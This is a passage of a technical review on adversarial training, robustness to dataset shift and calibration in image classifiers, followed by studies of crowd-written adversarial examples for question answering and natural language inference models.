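Yin and colleagues tried to remedy this by also training on low-frequency noise, generated to match the frequencies of the fog corruption, but accuracy in the thickest fog dropped from 74% to 46%. Matching fog's frequencies was not enough to make the network robust to fog. AutoAugment, a more varied set of changes that includes rotating and shearing the images, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

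Training with smaller attacks did not solve the problem either. Kireev and colleagues found that their best networks also did worse than ordinary ones in fog and at low contrast, even though average accuracy on the weather corruptions rose. A developer who expects fog would need to check accuracy in fog separately.

### Correlations across published models

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under a standard collection of strong attacks. They also tested the models, without attacks, on CIFAR-10-C and on two sets of natural images, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. Models that were more accurate under attack also tended to be more accurate on all three sets. On CIFAR-10-C, robust models tended to do significantly better than ordinary ones, especially those trained on ℓ₂ attacks.

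These results do not show that adversarial training caused the higher accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that the more robust models were often more accurate on ordinary images too. Some were also trained on extra data, which improves accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack. A larger network, or one trained on more data, could therefore score higher on every measure even if adversarial training did not improve accuracy on unfamiliar images.

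In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether protection against attacks survives a change of conditions. They tested 706 adversarially trained and otherwise robust models, 187 from published work and the rest their own. The 23 dataset shifts were the 15 standard corruptions, four sets of natural images for CIFAR-10, and four for ImageNet. They attacked the shifted images with the kind of attack each model had trained on, and also tried six unseen attacks on ordinary test images. Two of the six were pixel attacks with a larger budget or a different way of measuring it. The other four changed colours, moved pixels around, or limited how much the image could differ from the original as measured by another neural network.

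The model with the highest robustness on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was a WideResNet-70-16, a large network that Wang and others published in 2023. Without an attack, it classified 93% of ordinary test images and 76% of shifted ones correctly. Under the familiar attack, its accuracy fell to 71% on ordinary images and 44% on shifted ones. Under unseen attacks, its accuracy on ordinary images was 36%, so a developer who had tested it only with the familiar attack would have overestimated its accuracy under unseen ones by a factor of about two.

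The table gives the average loss of robustness, in percentage points, for the three main groups of models. The "ceilings" are predictions explained below.

| Training data and attack | Loss under dataset shift | Loss under unseen attacks | Ceiling under dataset shift | Ceiling under unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
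| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

Fog and low contrast were again among the worst conditions, costing the first group 30 and 32 points.

Li and colleagues report that the models with the most robustness at the start lost more of it under shift, which they see as a sign of diminishing returns. But these models lost more partly because they had more to lose. Averaged over both types of shift, robustness fell from 71% to 40% for the top CIFAR-10 model and from 43% to 25% for the lowest in their main table. Both kept a little under 60% of their original robustness, so the top model was still much more robust than the lowest.

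### The line and its ceiling

For most dataset shifts, a model's robustness on ordinary images predicted its robustness on shifted images very well. The points lay close to a straight line:

$$R_{\text{shifted}} \approx a\,R_{\text{ordinary}} + b$$

The fit usually had an R² above 0.9, so the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models. The researchers then used the line to predict the result for a hypothetical model with 100% robustness on ordinary images. This prediction, 100*a* + *b*, is the ceiling in the table. For fog on ImageNet, the slope *a* is only about 0.1, so raising robustness on ordinary images by ten points would raise robustness in fog by about one point.

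The ceiling is where today's methods would end up if developers kept improving them and the line continued. It doesn't prove that better results are impossible, and a few methods already lie above the line. Under unseen attacks, three variants of adversarial training scored 9 to 16 points higher than the line predicted. One of them ranked 70th by ordinary robustness but third when the researchers included the shifts.

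The line also fitted poorly in some conditions that developers care about: noise, fog, low contrast, ImageNet-A and a set of artistic renditions. The fit in these conditions got worse when Li and colleagues left out the weaker models, so the exceptions were mostly strong models, which are the ones a developer would choose between. A method called HAT lost 46 points of robustness under Gaussian noise, compared with 9 for the average model, and its ordinary test results did not predict this drop.

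Robustness to a given pixel attack predicted robustness to other pixel attacks fairly well, with an R² above 0.7. It also predicted robustness to colour changes. But among CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, it barely predicted robustness to attacks that moved pixels.

Adversarial training did make accuracy under Gaussian noise easier to predict from accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy barely predicts noisy accuracy among ordinary CIFAR-10 models, but the R² was about 0.8 among adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues think this is because noise damages ordinary models severely and very unevenly, and adversarial training limits the damage. A developer could therefore use clean accuracy to choose among adversarially trained models for noisy conditions, which would be close to guesswork with ordinary models.

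### Robust to attacks or robust to corruptions

*OODRobustBench* also includes two models designed to withstand image corruptions. PLAT is a ResNet-18 that the benchmark credits to Kireev and colleagues. CARD-Deck comes from research on compressing networks. The table compares them with a ResNet-18 trained with standard adversarial training and with the large network from the earlier example.

| Model | Clean images | Dataset shift, no attack | Familiar pixel attack | Dataset shift and attack | Unseen attacks |
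|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83% | 65% | 49% | 30% | 28% |
| ResNet-18, PLAT | 95% | 80% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| CARD-Deck | 97% | 84% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 93% | 76% | 71% | 44% | 36% |

The ResNet-18 trained with PLAT is about 16 points more accurate on unattacked shifted images than the ResNet-18 given standard adversarial training, but only the latter has a real defence against the attack. The WideResNet is far larger and has a much stronger defence, but it is also less accurate than the PLAT network under dataset shift.

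So a model can classify corrupted and unfamiliar photographs accurately and still be defenceless against adversarial attacks, and resistance to attacks does not guarantee accuracy in bad weather. A developer has to decide which kind of robustness the product needs and test for it directly.

The method of Kireev and colleagues is itself a mild form of adversarial training, however, so the contrast is not strictly between adversarial training and training on corruptions. Their method attacks the signals inside the network with very small changes and works best together with random changes to the training images. Adding it to AugMix, a popular recipe for such random changes, raised accuracy from 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on the ImageNet subset. Small attacks can therefore be worth adding to other training even if they give no useful protection against normal-sized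 ones.

Training directly on a corruption can make a network overfit to the strength used. Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images with Gaussian noise of one strength. Its accuracy was highest at that strength and lower when the noise was stronger or weaker. They then trained another network with half its images left clean and stronger noise on the rest. Its accuracy on the full set of corruptions was 85.0%, compared with 80.5% for the first. Both figures slightly overstate the benefit of the method, since Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in the test. Their adversarially trained network did not overfit in this way, perhaps because its training attacks were much smaller than the noise. Developers who retrain a model on a failure would benefit from keeping ordinary examples in the mixture and testing at several strengths.

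### Pretrained models and generated images

Since these experiments, developers have increasingly built classifiers by adapting large vision models pretrained on a big collection of images. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers, including many of this kind. They used an image generator to make pictures from 100 ImageNet categories and then gradually added one of 14 changes, such as snow, fog, sandstorms or a cartoon style.

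Several of the classifiers used the same architecture, the transformer ViT-B/16, but differed in their pretraining. The researchers divided the accuracy each model lost under the changes by the accuracy AlexNet lost, so a lower score is better. After ordinary training on labelled ImageNet photographs, the score was 0.93. Pretraining on a larger labelled collection lowered it to 0.72. Three models pretrained on ImageNet photographs without the labels, each by a different method, scored between 0.64 and 0.73. A version of OpenAI's CLIP, pretrained on captioned images, scored 0.48 after further training on ImageNet.

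This is consistent with Taori and colleagues' finding that larger and more varied data help with natural shifts, and it shows that the way a model learns from the same photographs also matters. CLIP's score may be somewhat too good because Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP and another pretrained model, DINOv2, to remove generated pictures that no longer showed the right object. This filtering may have removed some pictures that would have confused CLIP.

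Rankings also depended on the strength of the change. When the researchers added a painting style, the ordinary ViT did better than its rivals at low strength and worse at high strength. A developer who stress-tests at only one strength could therefore choose the wrong model.

*CNS-Bench* lists no adversarially trained models in its results, so it can't show whether adversarial training still adds anything after large-scale pretraining. AdvProp's larger gains in larger networks suggest that it might. But a pretrained model may already have learned much of what adversarial training would add.

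Dünkel and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and continued its training on a half-and-half mixture of ImageNet photographs and generated pictures that simulated shifts. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.34% to 37.57%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 80.15% to 78.11%. The improvement carried over from generated pictures to real ones, but the test resembled the training, since eight of the 14 simulated shifts were styles inspired by ImageNet-R. The comparison also didn't include a network given the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures, so it doesn't show how much of the ten-point gain came from simulating the shifts.

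## Image classifiers: confidence after adversarial training

Theory predicts that adversarial training lowers confidence, which improves calibration only where the ordinarily trained model is overconfident. Real networks may therefore become better calibrated on attacked photographs or photographs from a new source but worse calibrated on familiar ones.

### Seventy-one pairs of models

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the main paired comparison. It compares each of 71 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all built to withstand ℓ∞ attacks, with a conventionally trained model of the same architecture. Of these pairs, 49 are for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and five for ImageNet.

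The researchers recorded the models' answers and confidence on clean images and under two attacks. The familiar one was projected gradient descent (PGD), which most of the robust models had met in training in some form. The unfamiliar one, Square Attack, makes random changes within a fixed budget until the answer changes, and needs only the model's outputs. For CIFAR-10 they report these average calibration errors:

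| CIFAR-10 models | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally trained | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

They also report that the adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident than their counterparts, including on ImageNet and the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C.

The models in each pair differed in more than adversarial training. Some of the robust models had extra training data, which none of their counterparts had. One robust network with extra data classified 91% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 88% for its counterpart, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The researchers trained all the CIFAR counterparts with a single recipe, whereas the robust models came from dozens of projects with their own recipes. They trained one counterpart for each architecture,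 so many robust models share a counterpart and the 71 pairs are not independent comparisons.

### A calibration error that is too large

The figure of 0.67 can't be an ordinary ECE for the models that Grabinski and colleagues describe. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE can't exceed the error rate. The CIFAR-10 counterparts were 76% to 96% accurate on clean images, with an average of about 92%, so overconfidence could give them an average ECE of at most about 0.08. A classifier with 92% accuracy could reach 0.67 only if it were extremely underconfident, with an average confidence of about 25%, but the paper's plots show conventionally trained models with high confidence in nearly everything.

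The number may measure confidence on mistakes. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as a model's average confidence when it is wrong, *o*, and underconfidence as its average shortfall from 100% when it is right, *u*. These quantities are related to calibration as follows:

$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} = o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{right})$$

Suppose a network is 95% accurate, and its confidence averages 98% when it is right and 67% when it is wrong. Its overall average confidence is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 96.5%, which is only about 1.5 points above its accuracy. The network is very sure of many of its mistakes, but it makes too few of them to raise the average much.

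In an earlier workshop version by Grabinski and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 charts of "ECE" and "overconfidence" have the same scales, which could reflect a mix-up between the two but doesn't prove it. The 0.19 for robust models would also be surprisingly low for an average confidence on mistakes, since the top probability among ten categories is never below 0.10.

On clean CIFAR-100 images, the reported averages are 0.31 for conventional models and 0.30 for robust ones, so the large improvement disappears. The researchers warn that the CIFAR-100 figures are unreliable because the models make so many mistakes. The fall from 0.67 to 0.19 is therefore poor evidence that adversarial training improves calibration.

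The drop in overconfidence is more believable, but it means less than it seems to, because a model can improve on this measure just by becoming less confident in everything. Under this definition, a perfectly calibrated model that reports 80% confidence on every image and is right 80% of the time has an overconfidence of 0.80. Halving all its confidence figures would lower its overconfidence to 0.40 but raise its ECE from zero to 0.40.

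### Too little confidence on ordinary images

The RobustBench team's own measurements suggest that this usually happens. Using 15 bins, Croce and colleagues found that the ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images averaged 21% for models robust to ℓ∞ attacks and was about 4% for a standard model. The robust average is close to the 19% that Grabinski and colleagues report, but the standard model's ECE is far below their 67%.

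Most of the robust models were underconfident. Croce and colleagues found the temperature that gave each model the lowest ECE, and most of the robust models needed one below 1, which raises confidence. In the ℓ∞ comparison, the only overconfident models were the standard model and one trained to push images as far as possible from the boundary between categories, rather than to defend against attacks of a fixed size.

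The two papers mostly agree that adversarial training lowers confidence, including confidence in wrong answers. On clean images, which robust CIFAR-10 models classify correctly roughly 80% to 92% of the time, the lower confidence usually makes calibration worse.

Some of the underconfidence has causes other than adversarial training. The worst-calibrated model, with an ECE of 70%, uses a design that rescales the network's internal signals to a fixed length. Grabinski and colleagues found that this design produced unusually low confidence even without adversarial training.

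Temperature scaling removed much, but not all, of the difference between robust and standard models. Models trained against ℓ₂ attacks followed the same pattern, with two small exceptions. One had an ECE of 1.4% before scaling, compared with 3.7% for the standard model, and another had an ECE of 1.0% after scaling, compared with 1.1%. A comparison with a single standard model is weak evidence, and differences of 0.1 percentage points could easily come from the random seed.

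Correcting the underconfidence can also undo the benefit under shift. In the earlier medical-test example, adversarial training had the same effect as a temperature of 2. A hospital that recalibrated the adversarially trained model on ordinary patients would choose a temperature of 0.5 and get back exactly the ordinary model, including its overconfidence when the signal weakens. Real networks are more complicated, so some benefit might remain. Testing this would require fitting a temperature for both models in each pair on ordinary images and then comparing their ECEs on shifted ones. Croce and colleagues measured calibration only on ordinary images, and Grabinski and colleagues report confidence on mistakes for CIFAR-10-C, so neither comparison shows whether any benefit remains.

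### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A hospital that sends a model's low-confidence cases to a doctor needs the model's mistakes to have lower confidence than its correct answers. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and values below 0.5 mean wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

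Grabinski and colleagues give the AUC for two architectures on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the conventional model first and an adversarially trained one second.

| Architecture | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.96 | 0.83 → 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.28 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.98 |

Adversarial training made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on clean images, but much better at it under PGD. PGD continues to raise the loss after the answer has changed, so it drives a conventional network to high confidence in the wrong answer. The attack has also nearly changed the network's answer on the few images it still classifies correctly, so its confidence in those is low. Temperature scaling could not fix this, because it adjusts all the confidence figures together and leaves their order largely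 unchanged.

Grabinski and colleagues found that robust models' confidence separated correct answers on clean images from wrong answers on attacked ones better than conventional models' did, but that the advantage was much smaller under Square Attack, which was unfamiliar to the robust models. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 models, the AUC under PGD was 0.92 for robust models and 0.52 for conventional ones. Under Square Attack, it was 0.92 and 0.84. The advantage under Square Attack was smaller still on CIFAR-100, where the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.83 and 0.53 under PGD.

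The researchers conclude that robust models overfit to the attacks seen in training and are about as weak as conventional models at detecting their own errors under unseen attacks. But an AUC of 0.92 isn't weak. The robust models lost most of their advantage because the conventional models did much better than they had under PGD. Errors caused by Square Attack may be easier to detect because the attack stops once the model's answer changes, which tends to leave the image close to the decision boundary, where confidence is low. An unfamiliar attack designed to produce confident mistakes would be a harder test.

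The results on corrupted images resemble those for accuracy. Averaged over the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, robust models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than conventional models' did. It did so less well in fog and after changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy in fog and at low contrast, so in those conditions a robust model may make more mistakes and its confidence may be less useful for spotting them.

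A model should also have low confidence when an image belongs to none of its categories. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on photographs from CIFAR-100 and pictures of house numbers and textures. Most ℓ∞-robust models were worse than a standard model at distinguishing these from CIFAR-10 images by confidence, while ℓ₂-robust models were about as good as the standard model. A model that already has low confidence on familiar images has less room to lower it noticeably on unfamiliar ones. Extra training data could improve detection in a standard model but gave no similar improvement in robust models.

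An attacker may also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. If a diagnostic system refers low-confidence cases to a doctor, raising its confidence can keep a mistaken diagnosis from being reviewed, and lowering it can send the doctor many cases that need no review. Ledda and colleagues tested robust classifiers from RobustBench on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples also protected confidence against common attacks of this kind.

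Parts of the architecture also matter. Grabinski and colleagues found that an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 with a different method of shrinking its internal images reached an AUC of 0.98 under PGD and 0.99 under Square Attack, without losing separation on clean images. This method made almost no difference on corrupted images.

Researchers have recently begun to train for robustness and useful confidence together. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) study selective classification, in which a model may give no answer when its confidence is low. Their method makes the network output a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, which indicates how much evidence supports its answer. One part of the loss rewards accuracy and reliable uncertainty on clean images, and another pulls the outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image together.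 They report a better trade-off between robustness and uncertainty than earlier forms of adversarial training. A trade-off still remains, which is consistent with the loss of separation on clean images in the table above.

### Using attacks to set confidence

Three methods use attacks or unfamiliar images to teach a network when to be unsure. The first, AR-AdaLS, is the method by which Qin and colleagues gave easily attacked images less certain labels. It relies on the poor calibration of these fragile images, although the most fragile ones in ImageNet were an exception. It never trains on an attacked image, and it works in four steps:

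1. Attack every training image and record the smallest change that flips the answer of an ordinary network.
2. Sort the images by this distance and divide them into ten equal groups, from most to least fragile. Divide a separate validation set in the same way.
3. Begin training with ordinary labels, which give the right category a probability of 1.
4. After each pass through the data, compare average confidence with accuracy in each validation group. If confidence is too high, lower the label for the right category in the matching training group and spread the remainder evenly over the other categories. If confidence is too low, raise the label.

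The update for the label *p* of the right category in group *r* is:

$$p_r \leftarrow p_r - \alpha\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r\bigr)$$

α sets the step size. If α were 0.1 and a fragile group had 90% confidence but 80% accuracy, the label would fall from 1.00 to 0.99. The adjustment would repeat after every pass until confidence and accuracy agreed, with the label kept between chance level and 1.

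To test whether the attacks were useful, Qin and colleagues ran the same procedure with all the images in one group. Grouping the images by fragility lowered the ECE from 9.6% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 8.0% to 6.9% on ImageNet-C. Using the attack results therefore improved calibration more than softer labels alone did, on corruptions that were not used in training. The method hardly changed accuracy.

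*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) describes a method that trains a network on images altered to make it as confident as possible in a wrong answer. The network learns to keep its normal confidence on clean images and to become less confident as the alteration grows, rather than to classify every altered image correctly. At the largest permitted alteration, the training target is equal probability for every category. In use, the system rejects any image for which the network's confidence falls below a threshold.

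This training can also work against attacks that weren't part of it, because the network only has to detect that something is wrong. Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained only on ℓ∞ attacks and tested with several attacks under each of four ways of measuring the size of a change. With the threshold in place, their network was more robust to the unseen kinds of attack than a network given standard adversarial training or one trained on several kinds at once.

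Despite its name, the method doesn't reliably improve ordinary calibration. In Qin and colleagues' tests on clean images, its ECE was 2.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.5% for ordinary training, and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.1%. The method trains a network to be less confident on attacked images, which doesn't necessarily make its probabilities more accurate on clean ones.

RATIO, a method that Augustin, Meinke and Hein published in 2020, extends this idea to images that belong to none of the categories. It adds a
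second step to standard adversarial training. The developer takes an unrelated image, searches for the slightly altered version that makes the network most confident, and trains the network to give every category equal probability on that version. The network learns to keep its confidence low on unfamiliar images even when an attacker tries to raise it.

Croce and colleagues found that the RATIO network detected unfamiliar images better than standard models did, whereas other ℓ₂-robust models only matched the standard models. Two ℓ₂-robust models were better calibrated than the standard model on ordinary images, but RATIO was not one of them. RATIO's benefit is therefore in recognising unfamiliar images, and a high detection score doesn't show how accurate its probabilities would be on foggy photographs of familiar objects.

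### Cheaper ways to improve confidence

A developer could often reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling or with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several independently trained networks. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared many methods. According to Qin and colleagues, it found that better calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to shifted data, and that ensembles performed best under shift.

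Qin and colleagues compared AR-AdaLS with both methods that need less computation. The table gives the average ECE on corrupted images, in per cent. A dash marks a combination missing from their main comparisons.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 16.7 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | – | 14.0 | – |
| Same softening for every label | 10.1 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
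| AR-AdaLS | 6.4 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 6.5 | – | 4.2 |
| Ensemble trained with AR-AdaLS | 4.4 | – | 4.0 |

AR-AdaLS was clearly better calibrated than an ordinary network, but that is a weak baseline. On CIFAR-100-C, temperature scaling did slightly better than AR-AdaLS. Qin and colleagues lowered AR-AdaLS's calibration error to 13.2% by repeating the attacks throughout training, but this took much more computation, so they did not try it on ImageNet.

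The ordinary ensemble matched AR-AdaLS on CIFAR-10-C and beat it by a clear margin on ImageNet-C. Adding AR-AdaLS to the ensemble lowered the ECE further, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10-C but only 0.2 on ImageNet-C. An ensemble with ordinary label smoothing already reached an ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10-C, so the fragility groups added little there beyond what ensembling and label smoothing achieved. AR-AdaLS makes more sense where a product can run only one network, since an ensemble of five needs about five times the computation per prediction.

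Ensembles help partly because averaging lowers confidence. For example, three classifiers might each choose between two equally likely answers, always report 80% confidence, and be right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. When all three agree, their average confidence is still 80%, but the answer is right more than 98% of the time, so the ensemble is underconfident even though each classifier is calibrated. Under a shift that makes each classifier overconfident, the same effect brings the ensemble closer to calibration.

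This may also explain why researchers have disagreed about ensembles. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites Kumar and others, who found that ensembles of calibrated models were more robust and better calibrated, and Rahaman and Thiery, who found that ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

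Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts between training and test data. The tasks included assessing breast density on mammograms from a different scanner, reading chest X-rays from another source, examining tissue that a laboratory had stained differently, and identifying animals photographed in new places. These shifts are closer than simulated noise to what a released model encounters.

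Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever other method the researchers used. Calibrating each network before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. Classifiers adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of the adapted classifiers gave the best results overall. Several recent methods designed for calibration under shift did not clearly beat simpler ones.

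For a single network, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the confidence correction. The developer only has to refit the correction. RATIO also uses unrelated images, but requires attacking them and retraining the network. For ensembles, adding the images worsened the balance between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data.

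Roschewitz and colleagues also found that methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data. They did not include adversarial training in their comparison, but it involves the same tradeoff when it lowers confidence on all inputs. A developer choosing among these methods has to decide how much calibration on familiar data to give up for better calibration under shift.

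Severe shifts still cause very large calibration errors. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had ECEs above 55% on sketches of the same categories before any correction. The paper's method, designed for changes in the inputs, often reduced this to below 15% across several architectures. In a smaller test on cartoons, its ECE was 7.6%, compared with 8.4% and 16.2% for two other methods. The method corrects confidence for the shift and does not require the classifier to be resistant to attacks.

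## Language tasks: examples written to fool a model against ordinary examples

An attack on an image can change every pixel slightly, but there is no equally small change to a word. Researchers have therefore often paid people to write adversarial examples for language tasks. A writer types a question, sees the model's answer at once and earns a bonus if it is wrong. Researchers call this way of building a training set adversarial data collection. Several of the studies below used Dynabench, a web platform where people try to fool a live model.

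The method makes it easier to approximate the ideal experiment, because researchers can randomly assign people to write either questions meant to fool a model or ordinary ones.

### A trial with 741 writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran this experiment on reading comprehension. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions and highlighted the words that answered them. The researchers assigned 741 writers at random to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, and the third worked without a model. Both models are small by today's standards. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages for the same base pay. Writers working against a model could double that pay by fooling it with all five questions.

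Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, but the researchers used only some of them so that the training sets would match. For each passage, they put the questions that had fooled BERT into one set, the same number of randomly chosen questions from the BERT group into a second, and the same number of ordinary questions into a third. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The researchers built three larger sets in the same way for ELECTRA. They trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, a related model that none of the writers had tried to fool, ten times on each set.

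The adversarial tests used questions that Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had collected for *Beat the AI*, in which writers fooled BERT, RoBERTa and an older, weaker model called BiDAF. The table shows RoBERTa's exact match score, the percentage of its answers that match the right answer word for word.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Test: fooled BiDAF | Test: fooled BERT | Test: fooled RoBERTa |
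|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| Fooled BERT | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 |

RoBERTa gained 6 to 10 points on attacks that a different team had collected. BERT gained only 2 points on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, scored about the same on those that had fooled BERT, and lost 5 points on those that had fooled BiDAF.

The researchers also tested the models on 12 outside datasets from MRQA, a 2019 reading comprehension competition, including biomedical articles, news, school textbooks and trivia. On nine of the 12, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and on six of those nine the gap was more than ten points. On the biomedical set, BioASQ, its exact match score was 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled BERT.

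Averaging the paper's exact-match figures over all 12 datasets gives the same ranking for every model:

| Model | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random sample from the same writers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

The drop in scores depended on which model the question writers had tried to fool. When RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled ELECTRA, its average score was only about two points lower than with ordinary questions. Training on the fooling questions also made BERT's scores vary more between runs. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia, the standard deviation across the ten runs was 7.6 points, compared with 0.4 after training on ordinary questions.

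DROP was the main exception among the 12 datasets. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. But DROP's question writers were also trying to fool a model, BiDAF, so DROP resembles the adversarial tests more than it resembles the other outside datasets.

### Adding the failures to existing data

Because a developer would rarely train a model on its failures alone, Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to 23,100 questions from the original training data. On the adversarial tests, RoBERTa still scored 6 to 9 points higher when the added questions had fooled BERT than when they were ordinary. ELECTRA's smaller advantage from adversarial training questions disappeared.

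RoBERTa trained on the original data alone averaged 46.6% on the 12 outside datasets. Adding ordinary questions raised the average to 47.7%, and adding a random sample of questions from the writers who had tried to fool BERT raised it to 47.0%. Adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2%.

Questions that had fooled ELECTRA did no such damage and raised RoBERTa's average to 48.3%, but the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 49.9%. A developer who could add only a fixed number of questions would therefore still have done better with ordinary ones.

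### Why failures can make poor training data

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. They also found that the bonus changed what people asked about. In a sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among the same number of questions that had fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". BERT was probably good at dates and names, so writers who noticed this asked about other things. A model trained only on the successful attacks therefore gets little practice with some very common questions.

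Some failures reflect chance more than a lasting weakness. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with different random seeds and tested it on questions that the original BERT had always got wrong. On average, the retrained versions answered 19% of these questions correctly, though none had trained on adversarial questions. A developer who tests a fix only on the original failures would therefore mistake some chance variation for improvement.

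Faulty questions can fool a model too. In *Beat the AI*, up to three other people tried to answer each test question. At least one of them gave the expected answer to 88% of the questions that had fooled BiDAF, but only 83% of those that had fooled RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues note that some of the questions nobody answered as expected were probably valid but hard. If others had wrong or debatable answers, similar questions in a training set would teach the model mistakes.

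Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking writers to edit existing questions instead of inventing new ones, to keep the mix of questions closer to normal. A related method, counterfactually augmented data, asks people to edit a text until a different label becomes correct. For example, a writer might change a few words in a favourable film review to make it unfavourable without changing the plot summary. The plot then appears with both labels, so the model can't use it as a clue. In earlier work, Kaushik and others found that models trained on such edits did better on data from other sources. The edits target misleading clues directly, whereas a writer who is paid to fool a model can exploit any weakness.

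### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of attacks. If the developer retrains the model after each round, writers have to keep finding new weaknesses, and the training set might eventually cover most of what the task requires. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tried this for 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. In the last round, for example, one writer fooled the model with a true statement that the scientist Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts. To make so many rounds practical, the researchers used only ten passages, taken from old books. Each writer could work in only one of three groups. The first group wrote without a model, the second tried to fool a fixed version of RoBERTa, and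 the third tried to fool a version that the researchers retrained after every round.

Each group wrote 11,000 statements. After other workers checked the labels, 7,684 ordinary statements remained, along with 7,102 written against the fixed model and 6,911 written against the updated one. The researchers trained the same starting model on each set, then tested each trained model on about 1,000 new statements that eight experts had written about the same ten passages without using a model.

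Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but the gains then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written to fool the updated model was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on examples written to fool a fixed model scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

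The adversarial set was the smallest of the three, so its advantage did not come from extra examples. But three of the paper's authors, who expected many rounds of attacks to help, wrote about two thirds of the test. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much, though Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value.

The benefit extended to ALBERT, a language model with a different architecture. Its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% with attacks on the updated one. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with attacks on the updated model than with ordinary data, a smaller improvement than RoBERTa's.

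The improvement did not extend to new material. Wallace and colleagues tested the models on HANS, a set designed to catch models that rely on shared words, and on the "mismatched" part of MNLI, which uses kinds of writing absent from MNLI's training data. All three final models scored about the same as the starting model on both tests.

### More varied examples with fewer accidental clues

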